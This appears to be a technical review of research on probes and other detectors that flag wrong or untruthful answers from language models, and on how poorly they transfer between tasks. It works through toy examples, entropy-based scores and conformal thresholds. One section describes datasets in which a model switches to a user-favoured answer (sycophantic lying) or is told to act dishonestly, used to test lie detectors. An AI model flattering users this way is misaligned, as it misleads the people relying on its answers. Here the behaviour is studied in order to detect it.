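Cosine similarity is 1 when two weight vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Most pairs scored below 0.5, while TriviaQA and NQ, which transferred well, scored above 0.7. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so calling the vectors "orthogonal" overstates the result for this model, although the cosines were lower for the other two. Across pairs of datasets, similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with how well a probe transferred, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.35).

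The researchers also trained sparse probes, using the same kind of penalty as Vaddi and Vaddi to keep only a few weights. These were about as accurate as the ordinary probes, but most pairs of probes had less than 15% of their non-zero entries in common. The TriviaQA and NQ probes were again an exception, with more than 30% in common.

Training on a mixture of tasks did not solve the problem. Probes trained on six datasets together did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that dataset. Azizian and colleagues then took one probe from each of the six tasks and used labels from the seventh to find the best weighted sum of their weight vectors. This also did worse than the probe trained on the seventh task, so the best weight vector for that task was not a combination of the other six. A more flexible detector, with 16 small neural networks and a gate that chooses between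 them, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks, even when the researchers chose its settings using the test task.

A more cautious threshold accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected most of the right ones. The researchers used conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from labelled answers so that no more than a chosen share of wrong answers, here 30%, are accepted. On tasks left out of training, probes with their default threshold accepted 34% of wrong answers on average. A version of conformal prediction designed for multiple tasks cut this to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the right answers.

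In a plot of the hidden states, most tasks formed separate clusters, but right and wrong answers were much less clearly separated. A probe trained on several tasks at once can therefore easily learn to recognise the task, as happened with RAGTruth. Azizian and colleagues conclude that models probably have several "geometries of truth" that cannot be reconciled.

### A toy example

A small example shows how these results could arise even if a general direction exists. Suppose hidden states have three entries, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. On task A, the average hidden state is (1, 3, 0) for right answers and (−1, −3, 0) for wrong ones. On task B, the averages are (1, 0, 3) and (−1, 0, −3). The first entry separates right answers from wrong ones on both tasks, the second only on A, and the third only on B.

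The best probe for task A has weights proportional to (1, 3, 0). Dividing these by their length, √10, gives scores whose noise also has a standard deviation of 1. If the average scores of right and wrong answers are $d$ apart, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On task A, $d$ is 2√10, or about 6.3, and the AUROC is almost exactly 1. On task B, the average scores are only ±1/√10, so $d$ is 0.63 and the AUROC is 0.67. A probe that used only the first entry would have $d$ = 2 and an AUROC of 0.92 on both tasks.

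The second entry separates A's answers three times as widely as the first, so training on A does not find that probe. Nothing in A's data shows which entry will be useful on other tasks. On task B, the second entry contains only noise, but the probe trained on A still gives it three times the weight of the first.

The best probes for A and B have a cosine of 0.1, so they look almost unrelated even though one direction works well on both tasks. Two of Azizian and colleagues' other tests would also come out the same way here. First, B's best direction is not a multiple of A's, because it uses the third entry. Second, adding the two probes gives exactly the direction that training on both tasks would find. Azizian and colleagues took a similar match between summed and jointly trained probes as evidence of orthogonality, but a shared entry would also produce it.

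A small change to the example can also make the rankings worse than chance. If the averages on task B were ±(1, −1, 3), the probe from task A would have an AUROC of 0.19, while the first entry alone would still give 0.92. Below-chance scores like those Vaddi and Vaddi found can therefore occur even when two tasks share a useful signal.

A probe can therefore fail to transfer even when a general signal exists. But the example does not show that real models have such a signal. If the first entry were pure noise, the probe from A would score 0.5 on B, and real transfer scores are often close to 0.5.

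### Low similarity is weak evidence

Probe weights are also a poor guide to where right and wrong answers differ, because a probe may use some entries of the hidden state only to cancel noise in others. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested 150 probes covering 25 tasks, using hidden states labelled as "recovering" or "failed". It compared each probe's weights with its activation pattern, which closely matches the difference between the two groups' averages. The median cosine between them was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The weights also changed with the questions used for training, whereas the difference between the averages was stable.

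Comparing differences between averages avoids this problem, but these differences are also nearly orthogonal across datasets. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) used pairs of factual and hallucinated responses from three datasets: TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and two sets of dialogues. The average cosine between datasets, ignoring sign, was 0.116. Splitting TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories gave a cosine of 0.849 between them, so noise in the estimates alone doesn't explain the low figure across datasets. But 0.116 is still about nine times the 0.013 expected from random directions in 4,000 dimensions, and in the toy example a cosine of 0.1 was compatible with a shared signal worth 0.92.

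Lee and colleagues suggest that the datasets contain different types of hallucination, each with its own direction, and that formatting quirks are not the main cause. Splitting TruthfulQA in half does not show this, because the two halves also have the same format. One of their side experiments is evidence against it. They applied the direction learned from TruthfulQA's ready-made answers to answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written itself. The AUROC fell to 0.477, and the cosine between that direction and the one learned from the model's own answers was −0.095. The questions came from the same source, yet the two directions were about as different as those for two separate datasets.

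Nearly orthogonal directions can also transfer. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) averages the difference between right and wrong answers over 50 questions to get a direction, then uses it to choose among multiple-choice answers. In two small models, the directions for ARC (school science), MMLU biology and TruthfulQA all had cosines with one another between −0.15 and 0.15. The ARC direction failed on TruthfulQA, but on related MMLU subjects it was 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability. The paper attributes the failure to the low cosine, but that would also predict failure on MMLU.

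The lack of overlap between sparse probes is even weaker evidence, because the selected entries can vary within a single dataset, as they did for Vaddi and Vaddi. When several entries contain similar information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small changes in the data can change which one it keeps. Lee and colleagues trained sparse probes on five overlapping portions of the same dataset, and only four of the 20 most heavily weighted entries appeared every time. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* found no overlap between the neurons selected on BioASQ and on NQ with Gemma 3 4B, but its classifiers still transferred to some extent between every pair of datasets tested. The classifier trained on TriviaQA scored 0.868 on BioASQ, better than the one trained on BioASQ.

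### Truth, lies and flattery

Ying and colleagues tested whether detectors transfer across five types of truth, mainly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The types were definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional (claims about characters such as Peter Pan) and ethical. They used Gemini 3 Pro to generate about 1,200 true and false statements for each of the first four types, then filtered them by hand. The ethical statements came from an existing dataset. The researchers inserted each statement as the tested model's reply and averaged the hidden states over its tokens. The labels therefore record whether a supplied statement is true, not whether the model answered a question correctly.

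They also built a dataset of sycophantic answers, meaning answers changed to please the user. The model first answered science and mathematics questions on its own. The researchers then asked each question again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie and paired it with a case in which the user favoured the model's original answer. For another dataset, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie.

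Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the others (for example, 0.99 from definitional to empirical statements). But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and did little better when the model was told to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on the pretence data scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it tended to rank them backwards. This is unsurprising because the instruction to pretend reverses which statements count as lies.

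But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on only one type of truth does not find it.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the joint training included examples from every dataset in the test. The toy example shows why this matters. Add a task C, with averages of ±(1, 0, 0, 3) and a fourth entry that is pure noise on A and B. Training on A and B together gives weights proportional to (1, 1.5, 1.5, 0), with these results:

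| Probe | AUROC on A | AUROC on B | AUROC on C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on A | above 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Trained on A and B | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.73 |
| First entry only | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The joint probe is almost perfect on A and B because it combines what is specific to each, but it is not much better than the single-task probe on C. High scores on the training tasks therefore do not show that a probe will work on a new one. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

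The transfer among the five truth types is better evidence of a common signal, because the probes were not trained on the type they were tested on. But four of the types used the same prompt, and the same model wrote their false claims, which may have helped the probes transfer.

### Why Mahalanobis similarity fits better

Ordinary cosine similarity did not explain these results well. It was near zero for most pairs of probes, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly and pairs that barely transferred. Ying and colleagues replaced it with Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

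$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ is the transferred probe, $w_B$ is a probe trained on the test task, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data's hidden states, which measures how much each entry varies and which entries vary together.

The hidden states had 8,192 entries, but nearly all of their variation lay along fewer than 200 directions. If the data barely vary along a direction, a probe's weight there has almost no effect on its scores. Ordinary cosine similarity still counts that weight fully, so thousands of irrelevant differences can make two probes look dissimilar even when their scores agree. Multiplying by $\Sigma$ shrinks the contribution of these differences. The formula equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test examples.

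This raised the R² between similarity and AUROC after transfer from 0.56 to 0.98. The toy example shows the same improvement. The probe from A has an ordinary cosine of 0.10 with B's own probe and a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.32. For the first entry alone, these values are 0.32 and 0.74. The Mahalanobis cosines are closer to what one would expect from the AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.92.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) later proved why the fit is so close. The proof assumes that the test set has equal numbers of true and false examples and that the scores within each group are normally distributed. Under these assumptions, as the gap between the groups grows relative to the noise, AUROC and Mahalanobis similarity rise along nearly identical S-shaped curves, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line.

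But a developer cannot use Mahalanobis similarity to predict transfer without labelled answers from the new task. A developer can estimate the covariance from unlabelled answers, but training the probe $w_B$ requires labels, and anyone who has those labels can measure the old probe's AUROC directly. Mahalanobis similarity does help explain a failure afterwards. Its R² of 0.98 is high partly because agreeing with an almost perfect probe is nearly the same as being right.

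### Removing and adding directions

For more direct evidence, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets, removed its direction from every hidden state, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the dataset. After removing these general directions, and others common to groups of datasets, they trained probes on one dataset at a time. These probes still classified their own dataset well, but most were near chance on the others. The experiment is good evidence that narrow, task-specific directions exist, but weaker evidence for general ones, because the first probes were again trained on every dataset.

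A second experiment used LEACE to erase everything a linear probe could use to recognise one type of truth, then retrained the probes. Performance on the erased type fell to chance, while probes for the other types still worked on their own data. Some of these probes no longer transferred to types they had worked on before, but still transferred to others. Neither a single general direction nor a separate direction for each type would produce this pattern. In a model fitted to the results, most of the signal came from directions common to three to six of the datasets.

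The researchers also tested whether the directions affect what a model writes. They added each direction to the internal computation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the probabilities it gave to the right answer and to a wrong answer of the same kind on 1,024 factual questions. On average, task-specific directions raised the difference in log-probability by 0.05, which makes the right answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which makes the right answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. These small effects suggest that the model may not use the general direction when it answers factual questions. A detector could still use it, since a detector only needs a signal that accompanies errors.

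The relation between directions also depends on how a model was trained. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in Llama-70B and Llama-8B before the models were trained as chat assistants, and 0.62 and 0.59 afterward. (These probes used a stronger penalty on their weights than the ones that scored 0.55.) Further training may therefore change how well a detector transfers, even if the tasks stay the same.

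### Leaving out the target task

The best way to separate the two explanations is to train on several tasks and test on one that was left out. Azizian and colleagues did this and found large drops in performance compared with a probe trained on the test task. But that probe can also use features specific to the task, so some drop is expected even if a general direction exists. In the toy example, the first entry scores 0.92, while a task's own probe scores almost 1.

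*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a similar test. Across eight models, probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average scores between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets, excluding the one used for testing, raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 on five instruction-tuned models. For Mistral-7B, the score rose from 0.39 to 0.81. Joint training barely helped on three older GPT-2 models, where scores stayed between 0.50 and 0.56. At least in the newer models, the tasks seem to share some signal that training on one dataset misses.

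The two studies differ in several ways, so neither simply overturns the other. Cho and colleagues gave the models ready-made right and wrong answers, while Azizian and colleagues used answers the models had written themselves, which are what a detector has to score in practice. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a direction learned from ready-made answers failed on the model's own answers, which suggests that this difference could matter a great deal.

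Questions on the same subject can also behave like a different task if they take more reasoning to answer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) kept the subject fixed and increased the number of steps needed to work out whether a statement was correct. Probes transferred much less well after only a few extra steps.

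## Can a detector be trained to transfer better?

Training on many tasks at once should make a probe rely less on features that accompany errors in only one of them.

### More varied training data

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested this idea with 49 datasets covering 17 tasks. They used 41 datasets from 14 of the tasks for training and reserved the eight datasets from the other three for testing. The test tasks were answering short factual questions, summarising, and choosing how a text continues. Every dataset had right and wrong answers. Some of the wrong answers came from multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4-turbo wrote most of the rest.

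The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The researchers trained a small probe on the output of each head, kept the one or two heads whose probes did best on each training dataset, and trained a final linear probe on the joined outputs of those heads. The final probe used either logistic regression or the difference between the average vectors for right and wrong answers. The table gives the average accuracy of both kinds on the eight test datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

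| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference between averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The 41, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All of these, plus examples from the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Accuracy on an unseen task was about 70%, measured with a probe trained entirely on other tasks. The 79% accuracy required training examples from the test datasets, which a user with an unlabelled task does not have. Azizian and colleagues also left the target task out of their mixtures, while Ying and colleagues included it in training their joint probe.

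Accuracy rose as Liu and colleagues added training tasks, but 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The probes' advantage over simpler methods depended on the model. On the unseen tasks, asking Llama-2-7B-chat whether each answer was correct gave 65% accuracy, about five points less than the probes. The better probe beat the best simple method by 13 points on Mistral-7B, but by only one point on Llama-2-13B-chat.

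The researchers tuned the probe's settings on the training tasks alone, so the test tasks did not influence them. A bigger concern is that GPT-4-turbo wrote false answers for both training and test datasets, so a probe could do well partly by recognising GPT-4-turbo's style. This may help explain why training on examples from the test dataset raised logistic regression from 64% to 90% on one set of summaries. On TriviaQA, the rise was only from 71% to 75%. Style cannot explain all of the probes' success, because they still scored between 60% and 73% on the sentence-completion datasets, which come with their own wrong options. But none of the wrong answers were the tested model's own mistakes, and Lee and colleagues found that a direction learned from ready-made answers can fail on such mistakes.

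A stricter test with more similar datasets found smaller losses. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) held out each of four question-answering benchmarks in turn and trained four detectors on the other three. It kept the amount of training data about the same and used no data from the held-out benchmark to choose layers or other settings. AUROC was on average 0.019 to 0.046 lower than with training on the target benchmark, depending on the detector. The detector with the smallest loss also used probabilities computed from the new answers themselves, which do not depend on the training data. Varied training data seems to work well across similar question sets, but it still leaves a large gap across different tasks, even though it helps there too.

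### Removing the question

Another approach is to remove information about the subject before training. Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, do this with a method called question-answer orthogonal decomposition. At each layer, they take the hidden state at the last token of the question, $h_Q$, and at the last token of the answer, $h_A$. They then subtract the part of $h_A$ that points in the same direction as $h_Q$:

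$$v = h_A-\frac{h_A\cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q\rVert^2}\,h_Q$$

For example, if $h_Q$ is (2, 0) and $h_A$ is (3, 1), the part of $h_A$ along $h_Q$ is (3, 0) and $v$ is (0, 1). The detector keeps 15 layers and, within them, the entries of $v$ that best separate right answers from wrong ones in the training data. A small neural network then turns these entries into a score.

Yao and colleagues trained a detector on TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ and tested it on BioASQ's biomedical questions. Across four models of 2 to 30 billion parameters, the detector's AUROC was 0.72 to 0.78, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for the best of three earlier probes. Training it on BioASQ instead raised the AUROC by only about 0.02. The part of the hidden state along the question shifted most between the training datasets and BioASQ, which supports the reason for removing it.

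Removing information from the question makes the detector less accurate on familiar data but more robust on new data, so a developer has to choose between the two. A version that kept this information alongside $v$ scored 0.81 to 0.86 when trained on BioASQ, 0.06 to 0.07 higher than $v$ alone. Without BioASQ labels, it scored 0.65 to 0.74, worse than $v$ alone on every model.

The evidence that the subtraction causes the improvement is mixed. The main results come from a single training run. Over five runs with the largest model, Qwen3-30B, the method averaged 0.77, compared with 0.72 for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, a much smaller lead than in the single run. A detector given both hidden states without the subtraction scored 0.76 on that model, almost as high as the full method's 0.78. On Qwen3-14B the subtraction made more difference, raising the score from 0.70 to 0.77. A detector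 that used only the question, and so could not tell a right answer from a wrong one, scored 0.71 and 0.73 on the two models. Much of what transfers to BioASQ may therefore be an estimate of how hard a question is.

Yao and colleagues selected layers and entries without using BioASQ, so the test is fair in that respect. But moving from general to biomedical questions changes the subject more than the task, since all four datasets consist of short factual questions. They leave mathematics and open-ended writing to future work.

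### Measuring a different signal

A detector can also keep an ordinary probe but use its output differently. SpikeScore, from Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, follows the probe's score through a simulated conversation. After the model answers a question, the system sends it a series of follow-up prompts that become more challenging. The original answer and the later replies make 20 turns, and a version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier gives each turn a score $s_k$. SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in this series:

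$$\max_k\left|s_{k+1}-2s_k+s_{k-1}\right|$$

Three consecutive scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give 1.3 because the score jumps up and falls back, while a steady rise from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4 gives 0. SpikeScore is based on the idea that a model is more likely to contradict itself when the conversation starts from a false answer. The formula cancels anything that raises every score in a conversation by the same amount, such as a feature of the topic. This may be why SpikeScore transfers better than the classifier it is built on.

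Deng and colleagues trained each detector on one of six datasets, tested it on the other five, and repeated this for all six. They call this "leave-one-out", but each detector is trained on only one dataset, as in the first row of the table above. The datasets cover different tasks: trivia, common-sense questions, two kinds of reading comprehension, competition mathematics and simple word problems. On the datasets it had not trained on, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier averaged only 0.57 to 0.58. SpikeScore averaged 0.75 to 0.79, and ICR Probe, an earlier detector that tracks how each layer changes the hidden state, averaged 0.74 to 0.75. SpikeScore beat ICR Probe by about 0.04 on two of the four models and was nearly equal on the other two.

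Training on CoQA, a set of questions about passages, and testing on competition mathematics is one of the harder transfers. With Llama-3.1-8B, SpikeScore scored 0.73 to 0.74 on this transfer, depending on the random choice of follow-up prompts, well above the chance-level scores many probes get when the task changes this much. But the method needs 19 extra replies per answer, and an error that the model repeats consistently would probably produce no spike. The researchers also chose the 20-turn length after seeing how AUROC varied with length on the same six datasets. This probably raised the scores only slightly, because AUROC was mostly flat between 15 and 20 turns.

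TriLens, described by Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, needs no extra replies. It measures how undecided the model is at each layer. A technique called the logit lens treats an intermediate vector as if it were the model's final one and converts it into a probability $p_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. TriLens then computes the entropy of these probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

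Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. For example, it is 0.69 for two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 each, and 0.06 if the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. TriLens measures entropy at three points in every layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward part, and the running total to which both are added. A model with 28 layers therefore yields 84 numbers, instead of thousands of hidden-state entries per layer, and a small neural network turns these numbers into a score. They show how certain the model is but not which tokens it favours, so they should contain less information about the subject than the hidden states do.

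Yang and colleagues trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. TriLens had an average AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.738 for ICR Probe and 0.678 for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, and it scored highest on all twelve pairs of training and test datasets. However, all four datasets are for question answering, so the change between training and testing was milder than in the SpikeScore tests. For two of them, HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0, the labels came with the dataset, so they do not show whether the tested model's own answers were right.

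The higher average does not show that TriLens transfers better than SpikeScore. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier scored about 0.10 higher in the TriLens study than in the SpikeScore study, which suggests that the TriLens tests were easier, although the two studies also used different models. Yang and colleagues describe their transfer test as a diagnostic and do not claim universal generalisation. They also trained one detector on all four datasets together, and it scored only about 0.014 lower than separate detectors. This did not test transfer, because the detector was trained on every dataset used to test it.

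### Using a second model to read the answer

An ordinary probe works only on the model that supplied its training data, so each new model needs a new probe. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) avoid this by training the probe on a separate "observer" model, which reads the source documents, the question and the finished response but writes nothing. They average the observer's hidden states over the response from a middle layer, reduce this average to 512 numbers, and apply logistic regression. This works even when the response comes from a commercial model.

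Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on 15,090 of RAGTruth's human-labelled responses. Using observer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894 on RAGTruth's test set. Asking the same observers directly whether a response contained unsupported claims gave only 0.42 to 0.73, although the researchers tried just one prompt. Dubanowska and colleagues showed that pooling different tasks inflates scores on RAGTruth. Rathmayr and colleagues checked for this by scoring each task separately, and their best probe kept most of its performance, averaging 0.859.

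The probe transferred well between models. RAGTruth's responses come from six models, and leaving one out of training lowered the AUROC by no more than about 0.02. Transfer between tasks was less reliable. On HaluEval, which was not used to train the probes or choose their settings, they scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the drop there. But it does contain summaries, so training on the same kind of task was not enough for good transfer. The researchers used RAGTruth's test set to choose the number 512, but the nearest alternatives changed the AUROC by at most 0.007.

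An observer can judge only whether the supplied documents support a response. If the documents are wrong or do not contain the answer, the observer's score does not show whether the response is true.

### Combining several scores

Different detectors miss different errors, so a developer can collect several scores for each answer and learn how much weight to give each one. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) tested such combinations, known as ensembles, on answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 2.5 models. The inputs were token probabilities, measures of agreement between samples, and the models' own judgements of their answers. For short answers and code, logistic regression and random forests (which average many decision trees) generally combined the scores best.

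When the researchers trained and tested on the same dataset, the best ensemble beat the best single score in 30 of 32 cases. They then trained on one dataset and tested on another from the same field, pairing two sets of mathematics problems, two of factual questions, two of programming problems, and long answers about rivers with long answers about mushrooms. The transferred ensemble beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases and tied in two. It never scored more than 0.03 below an ensemble trained on the test dataset.

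The comparison gave both sides an advantage. The researchers used the test data to pick the best single score, which no user could do in advance, but they also reported the best of four ways of combining scores for each comparison. More importantly, the paired tasks were similar. Chauhan and colleagues did not test transfer between less similar tasks, such as from mathematics to factual questions, and warn that the losses there may be much larger. The weights could easily fail there, because a score that helps detect one kind of error may be useless for another.

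### What a few labelled answers can do

A user who can label some answers from the new task should first label a random sample of the answers the detector will have to score, and test the old detector on them. If 30 of 100 labelled answers are wrong and the detector has an AUROC of 0.70 on them, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.58 to 0.82 by a standard approximation. A sample of this size can show that a detector ranks answers at random or backwards, but it cannot reliably show which of two detectors with similar scores is better.

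If the ranking is good but the probabilities are wrong, the user can recalibrate. A common method, Platt scaling, converts the old probability $p$ into a new one using two numbers fitted to the labelled answers:

$$p_{\text{new}}=\sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right)$$

Recalibration keeps the answers in the same order as long as $a$ is positive, so it can correct a threshold but cannot improve the AUROC. If a detector ranks answers at chance, its recalibrated score for every answer will be roughly the average error rate.

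A detector often needs recalibration just because the error rate on the new task is different. Suppose half the answers in the training data were wrong but only 10% are wrong on the new task, and nothing else has changed. In the training data, a score of 0.8 meant odds of 4 to 1 that the answer was wrong. On the new task those odds are nine times lower, so the probability that the answer is wrong is only 0.31. Rathmayr and colleagues found this kind of problem without changing datasets. About 35% of their test responses contained unsupported claims, but only about 10% of those from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo did. At a threshold of 0.5, their largest probe had an F1 of 0.76 across all responses but only 0.40 on those from these two models. (F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the detector flags most of the faulty responses and few sound ones.) They conclude that anyone with a different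 error rate must set a new threshold.

If the old ranking is poor, the labels are better used to train a new detector. Ensembles suit small samples because they have few weights to fit. Chauhan and colleagues found that ensembles began to beat the best single score with as few as 100 labelled answers, and that logistic regression usually stopped improving at 200 to 300 on short questions. The best ensembles were also well calibrated on the datasets they were trained on, with an expected calibration error of at most 0.06.

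A user who trains a probe instead needs to limit how closely it can fit the sample. Rathmayr and colleagues trained one on all 5,120 entries of their largest observer's hidden states, with a standard penalty on the weights. It ranked its training examples almost perfectly but scored 0.80 on the test set. Reducing the hidden states to 512 numbers raised the test score to 0.89, and a stronger penalty worked equally well.

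Training on labels from the target task can also work better than training on far more labels from another task. When the same researchers trained probes on up to 428,619 question-answering examples without documents, the probes had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth. Probes trained on RAGTruth's own 15,090 examples had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89. The two sets of probes also differed in other ways, but after the researchers removed the largest of these differences, training on RAGTruth's own examples still gave an AUROC 0.08 to 0.21 higher.

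Some users need to limit the share of wrong answers they accept, and conformal prediction can do this. Suppose the limit is 10% and the user has found $n$ wrong answers on the new task. The user sorts their risk scores from lowest to highest, computes $k=0.1(n+1)$, rounded down, and accepts a new answer only if its score is below the $k$-th lowest. If the next wrong answer is like a random draw from the same pool, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the $n+1$ positions among the others, so the chance of accepting it is $k/(n+1)$, which is at most 10%. With 30 wrong answers, $k$ is 3 and the chance is 9.7%. With fewer than nine, $k$ is 0 and the rule accepts nothing. If one answer in ten is wrong, the user has to label about 300 answers to find 30 wrong ones.

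The guarantee holds only on average over all the samples the user might have drawn. With 30 wrong answers, there is about a 4% chance that the resulting threshold accepts more than 20% of wrong answers. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many right answers are rejected. A detector that ranks answers at random can meet the 10% limit, but it will also reject about 90% of right answers.

The guarantee assumes that new errors are drawn from the same pool as the labelled ones, and a change of task breaks this assumption. If the labelled errors come from trivia and the new ones from medicine, the new errors may all have lower scores. Giving more weight to trivia answers that resemble the medical ones can restore the guarantee, but only if answers that give the detector similar inputs are equally likely to be wrong on both tasks. Nobody can check this without labels from the new task, so the guarantee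 does not extend to questions that no human can answer.

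## Do detectors that need no correctness labels avoid the problem?

A detector that never uses correctness labels cannot learn the features that happen to accompany errors in one labelled dataset, so in principle it should work as well on a new task as on an old one, even when nobody knows the answers. Semantic entropy, the best-known detector of this kind, measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning.

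### From ten answers to one score

To begin the calculation, Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. They sampled one more answer at 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and treated this as the model's actual answer, to be marked right or wrong.

Next, a second language model groups the ten samples by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but not the reverse, so they go into separate groups. The second model also needs the question, because "Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to a question about France's capital.

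The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups. If group $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the probability, then

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

The standard version calculates each group's share by adding up the token probabilities of its answers. A "discrete" version counts the answers instead, so it needs only their text.

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of asking a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose six of ten samples name G12C, three name G12D and one names another protein. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten different answers would give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. If all ten samples gave the same answer, the entropy would be 0, whether that answer was G12C or the incorrect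 G12D.

The score applies to the question, not to a particular answer. In the example, the model's actual answer is probably right despite the score of 0.90. An ambiguous question can also get a high score because several answers are acceptable.

Long passages need extra steps, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split each passage into claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question, computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged the entropy over the questions.

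P(True) can use the same samples. In the 2024 version, the model reads its ten sampled answers, then its main answer, and judges the main answer "True" or "False". The prompt also includes labelled examples, but these may not tie the method closely to one task. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that examples from a different dataset usually made no difference to P(True)'s performance.

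### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets. Across the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for naive entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers. A linear probe trained on labelled answers from the test dataset had 0.687, and it did even worse when trained on one of the other datasets. Semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size.

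The design of the experiment favoured semantic entropy in two ways. The researchers withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions, so the models had to answer from memory. They did this partly to induce confabulations. The probe was also trained on few questions and used only the model's final hidden state. The probe in Kang and colleagues' later test beat semantic entropy.

### Results on newer models

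*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compares semantic entropy with a correctness probe on TriviaQA, using small models released in 2024 and 2025. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
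| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |

Semantic entropy still works on these models, but which detector is better now depends on the model. With Qwen3, a large share of both right and wrong answers had near-zero entropy, so the score could not separate them.

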